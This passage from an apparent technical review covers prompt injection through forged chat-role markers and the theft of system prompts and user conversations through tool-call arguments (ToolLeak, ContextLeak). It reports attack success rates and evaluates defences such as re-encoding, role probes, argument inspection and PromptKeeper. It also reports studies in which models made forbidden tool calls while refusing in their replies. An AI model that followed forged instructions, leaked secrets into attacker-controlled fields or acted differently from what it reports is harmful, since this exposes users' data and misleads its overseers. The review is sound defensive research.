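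A likely explanation is that models combine several clues about who is speaking, and special tokens are only one of them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for these clues inside four open-weight models. They wrapped passages from web pages in each role's markers in turn and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify from the activations which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

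The researchers then put real messages that users had sent to chatbots inside tool messages. The probes gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's message and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's, even though the markers around it were a tool's. Inside the models, text that sounded like a user looked much the same as text with a user's markers around it, and the style had more influence than the real markers.

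Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, and some versions stated that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the command scored lowest on the probe for resembling a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. Versions that named the user as the source were only 24% of the set but made up all of the top 5% of scores. A plain statement of who is speaking can therefore have some of the effect of a marker.

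Edelman and colleagues also tested style and markers separately in closed models, by showing a model a conversation and asking who had sent a certain passage. In one version, a message contained text typical of another speaker but no forged markers. In the other, forged markers surrounded random web text that gave no hint of the speaker. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes in the first version than in the second, while Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost none in the first but many in the second. The figures depended on how the researchers worded the question. Still, the results suggest that a forgery with both the right style and the right markers fools so many models because it can succeed with a model that relies on either.

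Zhan and colleagues' experiment with reasoning may also be relevant, because Qwen3-8B mistook a forged message without special tokens for a real one only when it used reasoning. Stronger models reason better, so they might be more likely to make the same mistake, although neither study tested this.

### Re-encoding text from outside

The most direct defence is to prevent outside text from becoming a special token. Hugging Face, whose software many open-weight models use, offers a tokenizer option called `split_special_tokens` that breaks special tokens into ordinary ones. However, it applies only to tokens that the model's configuration file declares as special. Many models have other single-token markers, including those around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which their configurations list as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The option leaves these markers whole without warning.

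Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 different tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 of the models, outside text could still produce at least one marker of this kind as a single token. In half of the 33, it could produce four or more. The affected models included Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss.

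To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers forged a tool result using only the uncovered markers. On the four models they tested, the attack succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points more often when these markers stayed whole than when they were split. Forged tool results succeeded 18 to 51 percentage points less often than forged system messages, but the option's failure here still matters because outsiders' text usually arrives in tool results.

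The researchers propose an encoder that covers all the markers:

1. The application keeps track of which parts of the input come from outside.
2. The normal tokenizer encodes the trusted parts, including the chat template's real markers.
3. A copy of the tokenizer encodes the outside text. The copy lacks the step that recognises markers, so it treats their characters like any others.
4. The software joins the resulting lists of token numbers and sends them to the model.

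The last step has to join token numbers rather than text, because converting everything back into text and tokenizing it again would turn the split markers back into special tokens. A few models, such as Kimi K2, need an extra safeguard. Its tool markers belong to its basic vocabulary, so the tokenizer could produce them even without the recognition step, and the encoder has to rule out those token numbers explicitly.

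This defence needs no training and deletes nothing, so a model can still read a manual that quotes chat markers. It changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool results from the two benchmarks. Agents completed 69.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Re-encoding works well against an attacker who copies the real markers, but less well against one who tries alternative spellings of them. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who could try more than a hundred alternative spellings on each model and keep the best. The table compares this attacker with one limited to six chosen in advance.

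| Model | No defence | Re-encoding, six alternatives | Re-encoding, more than 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best alternative used ordinary tokens with vectors close to those of the real markers, which is consistent with the swapped-vector experiment. An attacker can run such a search in private on a downloaded copy of the model.

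### Filters and detectors

Deleting anything that looks like a marker has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in their templates at random, enough to defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. The altered templates still worked better than plain text on all three models tested.

Chang and colleagues also tried defences that add text to the prompt, such as marking where a tool result begins and ends, warning the model about injections or repeating the user's request. On Qwen3 and Grok-3, forged templates succeeded more often against these defences than plain-text injections did with no defence. Two detection programs reduced the attack's success, but the agents then completed far fewer of the users' tasks. When the detectors found one suspicious passage, they removed the entire tool result, which often left the agent with nothing to work on.

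### Training a model to ignore imitations

*StruQ* (2024) provides the best evidence that a model can learn to tell real markers from near copies, though the models it used, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, are now outdated. Their standard prompt format had no special tokens, only headings in ordinary text, which an attacker could copy exactly or change slightly.

| Forged headings | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
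|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 96% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Changed punctuation, spacing or capitals | 89–92% | 0–1% | 90–93% | 0% |
| Spelling mistake | 85% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| Word of similar meaning | 61% | 0% | 73% | 0% |

Without the defence, an inexact copy of the delimiters worked almost as well as an exact one. This is a reason to doubt defences that rely on hiding the exact delimiters from attackers, such as changing them every session.

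StruQ combines a program that assembles the prompt with extra training for the model. The program replaces the headings with new special tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the outside text. It repeats the removal until none are left, in case deleting one copy creates another. The program only catches exact copies, so the training taught the models to ignore near misses. Half of the training examples were ordinary. Most of the rest had an extra instruction planted in the data, and in about half of these, made-up headings surrounded it. The correct response was always to ignore the planted instruction.

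The training had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers, but it did not stop attackers who used an automated search to tailor their text to each case. The most powerful of these attacks, which needs access to the model's internals, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-7B and 56% on Mistral-7B.

Training may help only against the kinds of forgery it includes. Edelman and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a passage, one on messages with misleading content and the other on messages with forged markers. They then tested both on forgeries that neither had seen. The table shows how often each copy identified the sender correctly.

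| Test | Before training | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

An experiment with a very small model suggests how this happens. After ordinary training on conversations, the model identified the speaker from the content of nearby text, so misleading content fooled it but forged markers did not. When the researchers trained it to resist misleading content, it learned to use the markers instead, but accepted forged ones as well as real ones. Its training conversations contained no forged markers, so accepting anything that resembled a marker worked as well in training as accepting only real ones. The researchers think this could explain why leading models that resist many other injections still fall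 for role spoofing. StruQ's training did include made-up headings, which may be why it worked so well against near misses.

### Detecting a mistaken role

The software that runs a model can always identify the true source of each message. If it could also detect which source the model assigns to the message, it could raise an alarm when the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model whether the user had sent a certain passage. This detected every successful injection on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But an attacker can plant an instruction about how to answer that question, which reduced detection to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. Asking also takes a lot of extra computation.

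Role probes avoid both problems because they read the model's activations, not its answers. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations, which they filled with random tokens between real markers. Their probe learned to tell tool messages from those of the user and the model. None of the training conversations contained an injection or even a meaningful sentence, so the probe could not learn to rely on style.

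The probe scores every token in a tool result by how little it looks like tool output to the model, and uses the highest score for the whole result. An attacker therefore cannot hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text, which could work if the scores were averaged. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag 0.1% of clean tool results. In a test on 1,000 clean conversations, it flagged none on either model, so the true false-alarm rate on such conversations is probably below 0.4%. It caught all 1,000 injections, and all 1,000 that came with an instruction to lie about the source.

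A broader test used more than 2,000 clean conversations from three sources and several kinds of forgery. It counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, on the grounds that the model can handle the others itself. The probes caught over 99% of these injections on both models, with no false alarms. Probes trained directly on examples of injections did worse, and so did probes built by Ye and colleagues' method, even though the researchers picked the best of more than a hundred versions.

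Another study also got weaker results from the older method. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used it to look for attacks in user messages by measuring how much a passage looked like a system message to the model. On a Qwen and a Gemma model, its AUROC scores ranged from 0.631 to 0.822, where 1 means perfect separation of attacks from harmless text and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The harmless texts used the same templates as the attacks, which probably made them harder to distinguish from attacks than ordinary tool results would be. A coding agent that reads documentation about chat templates would meet similar harmless text, so false alarms could be more common there than in Edelman and colleagues' tests.

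Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe. For a closed model, that means the company that runs it. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. Role probes also detect only injections that make the model mistake where text came from. If a forecast contains a sentence asking for a storm warning, the model might correctly recognise the sentence as part of the forecast and send the warning anyway, and the probe would not detect the attack.

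## How tool arguments become a less guarded outlet

Xie and colleagues recovered the hidden prompts for their six-agent study from the arguments of tool calls. Many of the models they tested would not repeat these prompts in a chat reply but copied them into a JSON field. The operator of an outside tool receives the arguments in full, so a secret can leak without appearing in the chat.

### Why a model fills in the field

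Suppose the weather app connects to an outside tool that draws maps. The tool's schema requires a `location`, so the model copies "Oslo, Norway" from the user's question. Developers train models to do this. If the schema also requires a field for the app's instructions, filling it in looks like the same task. Nobody has openly asked the model to reveal a secret, and leaving out a required field could make the call fail.

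Refusal training has concentrated on replies to users. A tool call has no obvious place for the one-sentence refusal a model can give in chat, and some interfaces let developers require the model to make a call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals fail to carry over to tool calls. They tested five open-weight models, three of them from 2024, on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version for a model with tools. Rules written in code then checked the arguments of any call, for example for a missing approval or a demand for protected patient data. If R is the set of requests that a model refused in chat, the measure is the share of R that still led to an unsafe call:

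$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in R : \text{the tool version of } t \text{ led to an unsafe call}\}|}{|R|}$$

The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's share was low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the share from 25% to 3% on Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% on Qwen3.

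The researchers also found an activation pattern associated with refusing. In four of the five models it was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring it to its chat strength prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls on four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. The tool versions also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

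Leading commercial models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with safety reminders in the system prompt, in about 5% of runs the model made a forbidden tool call but refused in its final reply. The study scored only the last reply, so some of these models may have decided to refuse only after making the call and seeing the data. GPT-5.2 showed the problem more clearly. It sometimes replaced sensitive data with placeholders in its reply but wrote the real values into a tool's arguments, where a filter that read only the reply would have missed them.

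### A parameter's name can be enough

In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, Pearcy (2025) describes a small demonstration for the security company HiddenLayer, using a tool that added two numbers but had extra parameters in its schema. The names of these parameters alone led Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Anthropic's desktop app, to fill them with the conversation so far, the names of tools from other servers, and the inputs and results of earlier calls. Another parameter led the model to reveal its system prompt. The recovered text closely resembled copies already online but had some new passages, such as one on the 2024 US election. Pearcy gives no success rates and notes that the responses varied.

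*Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025), HiddenLayer's follow-up, describes an attack that doesn't need a real tool. The researchers set up a simple banking assistant and put the definition of a nonexistent tool in the user's message. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did not call the tool, apparently because OpenAI's software rejects undefined tools. But its reply contained the completed JSON, including the system prompt and the definition of the bank's real tool for checking balances. The same approach worked on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT and Cursor.

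Rejecting a call to an unknown tool therefore comes too late if the user can see what the model wrote. The experiment also suggests that a request written as a tool call can get past a model's training even when the model answers in the chat.

### ToolLeak

Xie and colleagues call their extraction method ToolLeak. The attacker installs the product, connects a tool of their own and gives it a required field that calls for hidden text. Every copy of a given version has the same hidden prompt, so what the attacker learns on their own computer also applies to other users. If C is the hidden prompt and t is the attacker's tool, the information flows like this:

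$$C \rightarrow \text{arguments} \rightarrow t(\text{arguments})$$

The researchers list five conditions, all of which must hold. Breaking any one of them stops the leak.

| Condition | In the weather app | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden text is in the model's context | The model reads the system prompt before it writes a call | Leaving sensitive text out of the prompt |
| The attacker controls a connected tool | The map tool's owner writes its schema | Vetting outside tools |
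| A required field can hold useful text | The map tool requires a field of free text | Limiting fields to short or listed values |
| The attacker can see the arguments | They arrive at the map tool's server | Keeping the call from reaching an untrusted server |
| Nothing reliably blocks or redacts hidden text | The app forwards whatever the model wrote | Inspecting arguments before they leave |

The researchers first tested simulated agents, which they built by giving five models the leaked prompts of the six products. They compared ToolLeak with nine methods that ask for the prompt in chat, making ten attempts with each method. In the table, similarity measures closeness in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Edit distance measures differences in wording, so lower is better.

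| Simulated agent | Similarity: ToolLeak | Similarity: best other method | Edit distance: ToolLeak | Edit distance: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Cursor | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Windsurf | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Trae | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Copilot | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Claude Code | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

For every agent, ToolLeak reproduced the meaning of the hidden prompt far better than the other methods did, but its copies often differed noticeably from the exact wording. On Claude Code, its edit distance was almost the same as the best chat method's.

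The reference texts were leaked copies from a public collection. The methods can still be compared, because the simulated agents used these texts as their prompts. But the copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the scores don't measure how much of the real products' prompts ToolLeak would recover.

For the real products, the researchers had no original to compare with. They pooled all the sentences that any method had extracted and calculated the share that each method had found, using its best attempt out of ten:

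$$\text{pseudo-recall} = \frac{|P_{\text{method}}|}{|P_{\text{all methods}}|}$$

ToolLeak did best on 18 of the 25 combinations of agent and model, and often scored 1.00. That score means only that no other method found a sentence ToolLeak had missed, so a method that recovers a single paragraph scores 1.00 if the others find nothing. The researchers also checked the output by hand and found coherent passages on the agents' roles, tools and safety rules.

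With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, ToolLeak extracted text from every agent that offered those models. With GPT-5, no method extracted anything from four of the five agents tested, but ToolLeak worked on the fifth, Cline. Xie and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 not to write out such text and that something also cleans up its tool arguments.

ToolLeak extracted nothing from Gemini 2.5 Pro on Cursor and scored only 0.13 on Copilot, while the best chat methods scored 0.78 and 0.87 respectively. The chat was the less guarded outlet on these two agents, which the researchers attribute to strict filtering of tool calls. On Trae, no method extracted anything from Gemini. ToolLeak worked with Gemini on Cline and Windsurf, however. The leaked prompts show that both agents describe their tools in the system prompt's text, so a filter on the provider's own tool-calling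 interface might not have recognised their calls. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5 resisted on Windsurf.

Neither a perplexity filter nor a model trained to spot prompt injections flagged ToolLeak's tool description, which looked like ordinary documentation. The same kind of filter also missed the *QueryIPI* attacks.

### ContextLeak and the user's own data

A tool's arguments can also leak the user's private text. In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a tool description that got a model to forward the conversation when the user typed a chosen trigger phrase (*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*). *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) automated the writing of such descriptions and removed the need for a trigger phrase.

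In the researchers' scenario, an attacker publishes a harmless-looking tool and waits for people to install it. The attacker knows which agent the victims use and can experiment on a copy of it, but does not know their conversations, their other tools or their backend model. For the attack to succeed, the agent must choose the malicious tool and write private text into its arguments, and the tool's code must then send that text to the attacker. The researchers concentrated on the agent's part, because malicious code that forwards data already exists. They used 800 simulated users to train a language model to write tool names and descriptions that would lead the agent to do this.

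They then tested the results on 200 new simulated users, with separate tools for stealing the user's current prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. The last column covers only cases where the agent chose the malicious tool.

| Backend model | Tool chosen: prompt | Tool chosen: history | Tool chosen: tool list | Share of tool names disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (used in training the attack) | 92% | 89% | 86% | 65% |
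| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% | 84% |

Once Qwen3-8B had chosen the tool, it passed it the user's prompt almost word for word (0.99 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy) and the history with somewhat more changes (0.85). An older attack, designed only to get an agent to choose a tool, was nearly as successful at that, with a rate of 85% when targeting prompts. But when targeting tool lists, it extracted only 29% of the names, so getting an agent to reveal private text is a separate problem from getting it to choose the tool.

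The attack worked less often on a real product. In Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the history it handed over scored 0.77 for wording and 0.96 for meaning. Claude Code had 20 tools, while the simulated users in training had four to six. In other tests, the researchers found that the attack was less effective when there were more competing tools.

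Jia and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. First, they replaced the backend model with versions of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Two of these, StruQ and SecAlign, cut the rate at which the agent chose the prompt-stealing tool from 43% to 8% and 10% respectively. A third, Meta-SecAlign, left it at 42%. Jia and colleagues attribute the two successes mainly to a weaker ability to use tools. The quality of the arguments fell from 3.55 out of 10 to below 3, but without an attack the models still chose the correct tool 15% to 17% of the time, down from 18%, so that explanation seems incomplete. With accuracy this low, the experiment is also a poor test of what such training could do for a modern agent.

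The second defence was to scan tool descriptions before installation. Four detectors, including one made for MCP tools, missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools while wrongly flagging at most 2% of harmless ones. In the six-agent study, two other scanners had caught every takeover attempt, but those attacks involved a suspicious command. A ContextLeak description contains only a plausible reason for the tool to need complete information.

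### Letting the model decline a call

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe function-calling jailbreaks that exploit the same unevenness between replies and tool calls. In the 2024 study's original attack, the interface forced the model to make the call. The study also tested two defenses, on models that are now outdated. One let the model decide whether to make the call, and the other kept the call compulsory but added a short safety instruction to the tool's description.

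| Model (all 2024) | Compulsory call | Model may decline | Compulsory call with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 0% |

The safety instruction stopped the attack on these three models, but the researchers did not adapt the attack to it. An attacker who writes the schema would also leave the instruction out, so the product or the model's provider would have to add it. Wu and colleagues also found that Gemini's safety filter blocked about a third of the harmful requests under two other jailbreaks but none under the one that used function calls. Liu and colleagues conclude that products need to check schemas, arguments, tool results and the whole conversation, as well as prompts.

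### Inspecting arguments before they leave

Besides checking a call's format, the product can look for hidden text in its arguments. Such a check could work like this:

1. The software holds the finished call and decodes its JSON.
2. It compares every text value, including values nested inside others, with the system prompt and the tool definitions, looking for long runs of shared words.
3. If it finds a match, it redacts the passage or blocks the call, without consulting the model.
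4. It records which tool and field were involved, so that staff can investigate the tool.

The filter that Das and colleagues tested on chat replies does something similar, and a developer could apply it to tool arguments too. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested such a filter. It should catch long copied passages, but it could miss text that the model paraphrases, translates or encodes. Xie and colleagues therefore also want developers to train models to recognise and withhold sensitive text in any kind of output.

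Users' data is harder to protect because tools often need some of it. In the ContextLeak tests, even a simple attack that was not optimised to obtain the user's prompt received a close copy of it (0.84 for wording) when the agent chose the attacker's tool. A filter that blocked every such argument would also stop a search tool from receiving the user's question. Jia and colleagues leave this trade-off between safety and usefulness to future work. The conversation history may be easier to protect, since a map tool, for example, rarely needs the user's earlier messages.

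False alarms are a further cost. Gupta and colleagues' coded rules fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, and those of Cartagena and Teixeira on 3.8% overall. For an agent that makes many calls, this adds up. If a check wrongly stopped 2% of calls at random, an agent making 50 calls would run into at least one false alarm in about 64% of its tasks:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

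Checks in code can still help a lot. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden calls and redact personal data from tool results, the share of runs whose replies disclosed such data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the software.

Limiting free text reduces how much each call can carry. A field with n allowed values can convey at most log₂ n bits, so the two-value `units` field can convey only one. With a vocabulary of over 200,000 tokens, like harmony's, a single token of free text can convey more than 17 bits. The `location` field can't be a fixed list, but the app could cap it at about five words. An attacker would then need around 4,000 calls to extract a 20,000-word prompt through it, and someone would probably notice. The product has to enforce the cap because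 the owner of an outside tool writes that tool's schema. A tool that sends emails or edits documents needs long text, so the product has to rely on inspection instead.

Vetting outside tools can keep some malicious ones away from users. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that the protocol's specification falls short on security, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports that data leaks have already happened in products that use it. Pearcy advises companies to audit a tool's code and log its calls, and advises makers of agents to refuse to run tools with unused parameters. An unused parameter is a useful warning sign, but a malicious tool can easily avoid this check by making some trivial use of the parameter. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the user may not be able to see its code.

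Vetting tools does little to protect the developer's hidden prompt from ToolLeak, because the attacker connects the malicious tool to their own copy of the product. Inspecting the tool's arguments on the attacker's computer is also weak protection, since the attacker may be able to change the inspection program or record its network traffic. To keep the prompt from leaking through arguments, the developer has to inspect them on a server before the call reaches the user's machine. Local inspection can still protect victims of ContextLeak, since they have no reason to disable it.

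## What hiding, changing or publishing the prompt achieves

Inspecting tool arguments blocks one way for the hidden prompt to leak, but it can also leak through chat replies. Developers have tried to stop those leaks, to make the leaked text useless, and to do without secrecy. Most ways of hiding a prompt work against someone who simply asks for it, but far fewer work against someone who asks for a translation or infers the instructions from the product's ordinary answers.

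### Telling the model to keep its prompt private

The easiest measure is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model from revealing the prompt. Studies disagree widely about how well this works. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* found that such a sentence weakened every attack tested and made the core of the prompt especially hard to recover. But none of those attacks was designed to get around a defence.

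*Just Ask*, whose program learns which requests work, found much weaker protection on commercial models. It tested a plain ban on disclosure and a longer instruction that described the known kinds of extraction attack. The longer instruction reduced extraction by only 18.4%, which the paper describes as the practical limit for protection written into a prompt. Better wording might raise that limit. *PSM* (2025) optimises the wording to make the prompt harder to extract without making it less useful.

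In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) compared several defences under heavier attack. They gave 88 system prompts to each of three open-weight models from 2024 and tried 193 extraction requests from earlier research on every combination. A separate model then picked the most promising reply. A prompt counted as leaked if that reply contained even one of its sentences, verbatim or paraphrased. The table shows the share of prompts that did not leak, combined across five kinds of task.

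| Defence | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | Llama-3.1 (70 billion) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Instruction not to disclose | 9% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Fake prompt placed before the real one | 15% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Detector that screens requests | 24% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Filter on replies | 73% | 41% | 15% | 43% |
| Substitute prompt (ProxyPrompt) | 94% | 95% | 94% | 95% |

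The instruction made almost no difference here, probably in part because an attacker with 193 requests needs only one to succeed. It might work better on newer models, which developers have trained to give the system prompt more weight.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes what such training should achieve. By default, the model should keep the text of system and developer messages private, and should not paraphrase it or describe its structure in ways that would let someone reconstruct it. If a user probes for confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming that they exist. But it is usually allowed to tell users which model family it belongs to, what it can do and which tools it has. Someone planning a prompt injection can therefore learn about its tools even if the model follows these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

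A product can also screen requests. *Proxy Barrier* puts a second model in front of the main one, with instructions only to repeat each request. If the second model does anything else, the request probably contains an instruction to reveal or override the prompt, so the software blocks it. The paper reports up to 98.8% effectiveness, and the method works through an ordinary API, but it requires an extra model call for every message. Ordinary questions about what the assistant can do would probably pass the screen, and the answers can reveal much of the prompt.

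### Why matching text misses a translation

A filter on replies does not rely on the model to keep the prompt secret. Das and colleagues designed one that blocks a reply if it contains the whole system prompt or shares a run of words with it longer than a set threshold. In the weather app, a filter that blocks five-word matches would catch "I answer questions about the weather", since the last five words are from the system prompt. It would miss "My job is to discuss forecasts" and the Norwegian translation of the first sentence, "Jeg svarer på spørsmål om været", though both reveal the rule.

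*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested older models and concluded that filters that block replies repeating the prompt were insufficient. Results in *ProxyPrompt* suggest that these filters become less useful as models improve. The filter tested there returned an empty reply whenever five consecutive tokens matched the prompt. It protected 73% of prompts on the smallest model but only 15% on the largest, because larger models are better at following a request to disguise the text.

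Filters can also block good answers. Some prompts in this test contained worked maths problems. With the filter on, accuracy on new problems fell to 38% of its unfiltered level on the largest model and 5% on the 8-billion-parameter one, presumably because correct solutions repeated phrases from the worked problems. Requiring a longer match before blocking an answer would preserve more good answers but let more of the prompt through.

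A filter that compares meanings catches some paraphrases, but its accuracy depends on the software that does the comparing. One filter used a program trained mainly on English, so a prompt translated into French looked unrelated to the original and passed.

### PromptKeeper

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, tried to detect whether a reply depends on the system prompt at all, whatever words or language it uses. Their method relies on probabilities that the model computes anyway. If *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's question and *r* a reply of *n* tokens, it takes the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

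$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid s, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

A reply that draws on the prompt should be easier to predict from it, so its *M* should be higher. This is as true of a French translation as of an exact copy. The test then works as follows:

1. Before launch, the developer collects replies that the model wrote with the system prompt, and replies that it wrote without the prompt to unrelated questions. The software records how *M* is distributed in each group.
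2. For each new reply, the software calculates *M* and looks up how common that value is in the first group, g_with(*M*), and in the second, g_without(*M*).
3. It divides one by the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}$$

4. If Λ is below a threshold *c*, the reply looks like one written without the prompt, and the user receives it. Otherwise the software treats it as a leak.

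PromptKeeper thus assumes a leak until the numbers suggest otherwise. The developer sets α, the share of leaking replies that may slip through, and this determines the threshold:

$$\Pr(\Lambda < c \mid \text{leak}) = \alpha$$

The main tests used an α of 5%. The first group includes harmless replies as well as leaks, because every reply written with the prompt depends on it to some degree. A strict setting therefore replaces some ordinary answers too. Raising α let the models follow their system prompts more closely but weakened protection slightly.

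When PromptKeeper finds a leak, it has the model answer again with a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. It does this because a refusal can give information away. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an email assistant whose prompt limits drafts to 100 words. When the service blocked leaks by returning nothing, a user could tell from the empty response that their guess at the limit was close. With PromptKeeper, the service responded the same way to right and wrong guesses.

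The dummy prompt also has a drawback, since it leaves out the developer's rules. If only the system prompt stops the weather app from writing history essays, the app can write one in a regenerated reply.

The researchers tested PromptKeeper on two small models from 2024, using 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots. One attack used 16 known types of extraction request. The other asked only ordinary questions and had a program reconstruct the prompt from the answers. The table gives the word overlap between the real prompt and what the attacker obtained, where 100 is a perfect match. The last row shows the overlap that arises by chance when the model has no system prompt to leak.

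| Defence | Llama-3.1 8B: extraction requests | Llama-3.1 8B: ordinary questions | Mistral 7B: extraction requests | Mistral 7B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| Model that rewrites suspicious requests | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| Filter that compares meanings | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
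| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

Against extraction requests, PromptKeeper removed about 99% of the overlap above the chance level on both models. Against ordinary questions, it removed 78% on Llama and 60% on Mistral, while the other defences had little effect. But an assistant has to follow its prompt to be useful, so each answer gives the attacker a little more evidence about the prompt. The extraction requests came from earlier research, so the test doesn't show how well PromptKeeper would work against requests written to defeat it.

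The test needs no extra pass through the model, which generates a second reply only when the first looks suspicious. If a product shows replies as the model writes them, the software can switch to the dummy prompt partway through. However, the developer needs the probability of every token, which companies that rent out closed models often do not provide. If the prompt changes with each question, the software would also have to measure the two distributions again each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest preparing them in advance for products that choose from a few fixed prompts.

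### Replacing the prompt with an unreadable one

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, accept that prompts leak and try to make the leaked text worthless. Their software looks for a substitute prompt that produces the same behaviour as the original but cannot be read. It starts from a random substitute, compares the model's answers to sample questions under both prompts, and adjusts the substitute to reduce the difference. If *s* is the original, *u* a sample question and ℓ the difference between the two answers, the goal is to find the substitute *s′* that minimises

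$$\sum_{u} \ell(s, s', u)$$

The researchers first built substitutes out of ordinary tokens, but these revealed too much. The substitute for an instruction to use a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but still contained the words "Speak pirate tone". They then adjusted the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, which need not correspond to any words. On Llama-3.1 8B, about 26% of 105 extraction requests recovered at least nine-tenths of the plain pirate prompt, and none recovered the substitute. The model's answers stayed about as close to the originals as before.

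Pape and colleagues also considered an attacker who had both the model and the substitute's vectors. The best attack recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" among meaningless text. Few attackers would have that much access, but they would hardly need it for this prompt, because they could infer the accent from a few of the assistant's replies.

*The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stealing a prompt's words from stealing its function. A functional copy makes the model give the same answers, even if the wording is entirely different. The survey describes a program that infers such a prompt from pairs of questions and answers. Obfuscating the prompt cannot prevent this, because obfuscation is designed to leave the answers unchanged.

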